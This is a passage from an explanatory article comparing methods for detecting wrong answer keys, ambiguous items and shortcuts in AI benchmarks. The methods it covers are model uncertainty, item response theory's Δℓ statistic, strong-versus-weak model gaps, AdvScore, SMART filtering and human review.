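| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.311 | 0.307 | 0.303 | 0.286 |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.175 | 0.165 |

Uncertainty helped slightly in all three cases. Compared with always predicting the average, using both kinds of information reduced the squared error by about a third on the biopsychology questions, 19% on the reading questions and 15% on the medical questions. Uncertainty alone reduced it by 23%, 8% and 5%, respectively.

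The measure also depends on the answer key, because it is the probability that each model gave to the option marked correct. The program could therefore mistake a question with a wrong key for a hard one. Exam boards can usually check for this by looking at how many good students chose each option, but builders of tests such as SimpleQA have no student answers to use.

Zotos and colleagues found that the models need to be good enough to answer the questions, but without complete confidence. They used several models of different sizes, and the program set the weight for each one. Larger models' confidence was more useful on the medical exam than on the biopsychology questions. A benchmark builder who wants to estimate how difficult questions are for people would therefore have to choose models for each subject and replace them as better ones become available.

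## Using the pattern of answers across many models

Benchmark builders can run the check that exam boards use, with models in place of students. The check depends on which models missed a question, not only how many. Stronger models should do better than weaker ones on a hard but sound question. They may do worse if the answer key is wrong, because they are more likely to know the right answer and be marked wrong for it.

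*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two questions. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi, while "Who founded Tbilisi?" is hard but clear. The same share of test-takers might get each one right, but those who answer the clear question correctly are mostly the ones who know more, while success on the ambiguous question depends largely on which Georgia comes to mind.

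### A curve for each question

Item response theory, which exam researchers have used for decades, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's properties from a table of right and wrong answers. In its four-parameter version, a model of ability θ matches the key with probability

$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The average model has an ability of 0, and the standard deviation is 1. Plotted against ability, the formula gives an S-shaped curve with these parameters:

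- *b*, the difficulty, is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
- *a*, the discrimination, is how steeply the curve changes there.
- *c*, the floor, is the probability for a very weak model, about 0.25 if it guesses among four options.
- *d*, the ceiling, is the probability for an arbitrarily strong model.

The ceiling should be near 1 for a sound question, however hard, and near 0 for a question with a wrong key. For example, when *a* = 2, *b* = 0.5, *c* = 0.25 and the ceiling is 1, a model of ability −0.5 matches the key 34% of the time and a model of ability 1.5 matches it 91% of the time. If the ceiling is 0 instead, the same models match it 22% and 3% of the time.

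Suppose six models, with abilities −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, answer two questions. The three strongest get the first question right, and the three weakest get the second one right, so accuracy is 50% on both. To tell the questions apart, one can fit each twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compare the fits using ℓ, the average natural logarithm of the probabilities a curve gives to the observed answers. A higher ℓ means a better fit.

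With a ceiling of 1, the curve can only rise with ability. It fits the first question almost perfectly by jumping from near 0 to near 1 between the third and fourth models, so ℓ is about 0. With a ceiling of 0, the curve can only fall, so its best fit is a flat line at 0.5, which gives ℓ = ln 0.5, or about −0.69. For the second question, the two results are reversed.

| Question | Answers, weakest to strongest model | ℓ with ceiling 1 | ℓ with ceiling 0 | Difference Δℓ |
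|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right, right | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Second | right, right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong | −0.69 | 0 | +0.69 |

The difference Δℓ = ℓ(*d* = 0) − ℓ(*d* = 1) is positive when the answers look like those to a question with a wrong key.

### Finding wrong keys with 114 models

Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the company Writer developed this test in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They collected answers from 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks contain four-option science and mathematics questions. The other four ask which of several responses to a prompt is best, and the answer key is the response the benchmark's builders marked as best.

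They first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which stronger models tended to do better, so that wrong answer keys would not distort the ability scale. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted each item separately. Ranking items by the fitted ceiling alone worked less well. About two thirds of the items had a ceiling above 0.999, so it barely distinguished them, and the fitting procedure sometimes converged to a poor solution. It gave one item with a wrong key a ceiling of 0.73.

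| Items ranked by | Wrong keys in the top 100 | Wrong keys in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Δℓ | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Fitted ceiling | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| Misses by the ten strongest models | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Misses by all models | 80.0% | 73.5% |

Counting misses by only the ten strongest models, instead of by all of them, raises the share of wrong answer keys in the top 200 items by 18 percentage points, and the full statistical method adds another 3.5. These figures leave out subjective items, where more than one answer is acceptable. Of the 874 items with a positive Δℓ, 81% had a wrong key or were subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

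One of the highest scores, 0.385, belongs to an item that asks for a JavaScript function returning two counts. The response marked as correct has the counts in round brackets, so JavaScript returns only the second. Another item asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer marked as correct is 150. The right answer, 240, isn't among the options, and the error comes from GSM8K, the source of the question.

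The method needs many models. When Land and Bikel reduced the panel to 29 models, the share of the top 100 questions with wrong answer keys fell from 98% to 90%. With 15 models it was 85%, no better than counting misses by the ten strongest models. With seven it was 71%, while a plain count of misses reached 75%. Six filter models, as in ComparisonQA-Hard, would probably be too few.

### How far to trust the 95%

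The 95% figure measures agreement with another model's judgment. Checking about 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so GPT-5.4 labelled each item after reading up to three models' arguments for the answer key and up to three for the leading alternative. If GPT-5.4 shares a mistake with the other strong models, a correct key counts as a detected error. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out mistakes that strong models share. Land and Bikel also read every item that scored above 0.05, except those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-5.4 had found many real faults, but it sometimes judged the key correct where Land and Bikel thought either answer was acceptable.

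For GPQA, they assumed that every key was correct, because judging the questions takes an expert. Six of its 165 items had a positive Δℓ and therefore counted as false alarms. On these items, weaker models seem to guess while stronger ones agree on a plausible wrong option, so a sound question can produce the same pattern as a wrong key. Some of the six keys might also be wrong, in which case the method raised fewer than six false alarms.

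The fit leaves out 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because they don't distinguish strong models from weak ones. Most are items that every model got right, but they include the 27 that every model failed. Land and Bikel inspected these 27 by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and five to be subjective. In four of the 22, the response marked as correct miscopies the fraction it is supposed to simplify. The method therefore cannot score the items that a strict adversarial filter would be most certain to keep.

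This gap matters more on very hard tests. On *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the eight strongest models all failed the same 110 of the 223 tasks. Their answers can't show whether those tasks are sound.

Ambiguous questions get a high score only if strong models agree on a reading that differs from the one in the answer key. In one item, a carriage costs $15 for the first paid hour and "twice the cost" for each later hour. The reference answer uses $30 for every later hour, but the strongest reasoning models all doubled the price again with each hour. If they had split evenly between the two readings, the curve would have been flat and Δℓ close to zero.

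This method cannot detect shortcuts. If a cue helps only strong models, as the legal phrasing in Ovcharov's judges' exam helped GPT-5.6, accuracy rises with ability just as it does on a good question.

Wrong keys will also be harder to find if models learn them from published benchmarks. One model in the panel, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the key on 78% of the suspect preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it to them, but they can't tell which.

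### Two models, or four

A cruder version of the idea needs only one strong model and one weak one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection chose tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and receives a reward for correct answers. Reflection dropped mathematics and science questions on which the strong model did worse than the weak one, because their reference answers were more likely to be wrong. It kept a web-search task if the strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher than the weak model's, or if the weak model never succeeded.

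The second condition lets through tasks that both models always fail, including some whose reference answers are wrong. A task can meet the first condition by luck. Suppose each model gets eight attempts, so one extra success adds 12.5 points. If both models have a 50% chance of success on each attempt, the one assumed to be stronger will still score higher about 40% of the time.

These rules also suit training better than testing. Reflection discarded command-line tasks that a strong model failed on every attempt, though it acknowledged that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is broken. A benchmark builder who did the same would remove the questions that leave room for future models to improve. Keeping only questions on which a strong model beats a weak one would also exaggerate the gap between those two models, whereas adversarial selection lowers the score of the model used to filter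 the questions.

Reflection uses a more informative check on science questions taken from online forums. A model solves each question several times, and a second model compares the attempts with the reference answer. If several attempts agree with each other but not with the reference, the reference may be wrong. If a rejected attempt is defensible under another reading of the question, the question may be ambiguous. If equivalent answers receive different marks, the grading is at fault.

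*ARCH-B*, which tests whether models can match photographs and drawings of the same building, used its four filter models only to decide which questions people should look at. Two researchers reviewed the 1,013 questions that passed the filter and kept 354. They checked whether each question had a single right answer, used the correct types of image and could be solved by a person.

| Screening models that were right | Sent to review | Kept | Accuracy of other models on those kept |
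|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 147 | 33 (22%) | 28.7% |
| 1 of 4 | 256 | 77 (30%) | 41.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 610 | 244 (40%) | 59.0% |

The questions that all four models missed were the least likely to survive review, as error enrichment would predict. The percentages aren't rates of faulty questions, because the researchers knew how many of the four models had answered each question correctly, which may have influenced their decisions, and they also balanced the final set across types of question. The last column shows that the difficulty carried over to models that weren't used in the screening.

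### Comparing models with people

All these methods judge a question by models alone. AdvScore, the measure that Sung and colleagues propose, also uses human answers, and is high for questions that skilled people get right and skilled models get wrong. It starts from a simpler item response model, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, fitted to people and models together. The score for a question is

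$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1+\delta}\,(1+\kappa)$$

The margin μ is the estimated probability that an above-average person answers correctly minus the same probability for an above-average model. The discount δ is how much that probability varies among the most skilled people, which Sung and colleagues use as a sign of ambiguity. The bonus κ equals 1 − e⁻ᵃ, so it grows with the question's discrimination. For AdvQA, their own set of questions, the averages are μ = 0.17, δ = 0.08 and κ = 0.93, which give a score of about 0.30. The published score, an average over the individual questions, is 0.31.

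Because the score compares models with people, it shows when a test is no longer especially hard for models. Sung and colleagues recalculated it for four datasets with the models available each year from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe, a set of trivia questions written to fool models, began with the highest score and then lost much of it. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, which means skilled models now do better on them than skilled people.

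AdvScore's protection against ambiguous questions is weak. The discount can never remove more than a third of a question's score, because the average deviation of a set of probabilities cannot exceed 0.5. It can also miss ambiguity entirely. If skill makes no difference to who gets the Georgia question right, the fitted probability is about the same for every expert, so δ is close to zero. The score stays low in that case because the margin is also close to zero. A question whose answer key repeats a popular misconception could even score highly, since people would match the key and well-informed models would not.

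The human answers also take a lot of work to collect. For AdvQA alone, Sung and colleagues gathered 1,839 responses from 172 people, some of them at a live quiz competition.

### Trimming existing benchmarks

Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, start from published benchmarks and remove questions that no longer help to compare models. They ran seven open models from different companies and took out three kinds of question:

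- questions that all seven answered correctly with a confidence above 0.8, except for a random tenth
- questions that all seven answered correctly, with the same confidence, when they saw only the options
- half of each group of very similar questions

They treat a correct answer given without seeing the question as a sign of memorisation, though it can also come from a shortcut. The rule is strict because it flags a question only when all seven models succeed. It flagged about 4% of the questions in MMLU and none in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

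The filter cut MMLU from 14,042 questions to 8,000, and ARC, a set of school science questions, from 3,530 to 1,097. The ranking of 29 models hardly changed. For ARC, the correlation between the models' scores and human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' responses, rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Random cuts of the same size left it at 0.77. The filter barely changed the correlation for the other two benchmarks.

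SMART filtering uses confidence in the opposite way to a search for wrong answer keys, because it removes questions that models answer confidently and correctly. Most questions with wrong keys stay, so their share grows, an effect Gupta and colleagues warn about. If filtering cut MMLU from 14,042 questions to 8,000 and kept every faulty one, the faulty share would rise by a factor of about 1.8.

### What each method needs and can miss

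| Method | Uses the key? | Answers or probabilities | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping questions with high uncertainty | No | Probabilities, repeated answers or stated confidence from at least one model | Several right answers; weak shortcuts; wrong keys on subjects the models don't know |
| Δℓ | Yes | Right or wrong marks from dozens of models | All shortcuts; wrong keys that every model fails; ambiguity that splits strong models |
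| Gap between a strong and a weak model | Yes | Several attempts by two models | Shortcuts that only the strong model can use; wrong keys that only the strong model matches |
| AdvScore | Yes | Marks from many people and several models | Wrong keys that people match and models don't |
| SMART filtering | Yes | Probabilities from several strong models | Most wrong keys and ambiguous questions; cues that not all the models can use |

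Uncertainty is the only one of these signals that a builder can measure before there is an answer key, and it takes only one model. Δℓ doesn't need probabilities, so it works with closed models and published results. It is better suited to checking a finished benchmark than to sifting a large pool, since running 114 models on ComparisonQA's 283,455 candidates would take about 32 million answers.

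None of the methods reliably detects shortcuts. The options-only check in SMART filtering comes closest, and a benchmark builder could add it to any of the other methods.

### Discarding a question or sending it to a reviewer

How accurate a signal must be depends on what the benchmark builder does with the flagged questions. Gupta and colleagues tried to find wrong answer keys in MMLU by flagging questions that all their models answered wrongly with a confidence above 0.8. This flagged about 1.4% of the benchmark, or roughly 197 questions, but nearly half of them had correct keys. They dropped the step because people would have had to check the results.

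Discarding all 197 listed questions would have removed almost 100 of the hardest sound ones, a problem that also arose with the suspicious film-review labels in SST-2. The list is very useful to a reviewer, who could find about 100 faulty questions by checking 197 instead of 14,042 and would lose only a little checking time on each false alarm. Land and Bikel likewise treat a high Δℓ as a reason to review an item, not as proof that its key is wrong.

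Reviewers can also correct a question. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) corrected a benchmark of 4,917 items in which a model must choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. They flagged the 363 items where at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the answer key. Three lexicographers then independently chose a sense for each flagged item, without seeing the key or the models' choices. If at least two of them chose the same sense, it became the new key.

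The lexicographers changed 211 keys, confirmed 96 and removed 56 items. Discarding every flagged item would have lost 307 usable items to remove 56. One corrected item concerns talks held during "the past week". The old key defined "week" as seven days starting on a Sunday, and the new one defines it as any seven days in a row.

Human review doesn't remove the influence of the models that flagged the items. People checked only the items where GPT-5.5's answer differed from the key, so every change moved a key towards an answer that at least one strong model chose. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that this gives language models an advantage. The lexicographers' screen may also have steered them, because it highlighted the senses that earlier annotators or the models had found plausible. The keys for the other 4,554 items weren't reviewed, so the overall error rate is unknown.

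A builder can estimate how many faulty questions the flagging misses by adding randomly chosen unflagged questions to the same review queue, without telling the reviewers which are which. If the reviewers check 300 unflagged questions and find no faults, the error rate among all the unflagged questions is probably below 1%.
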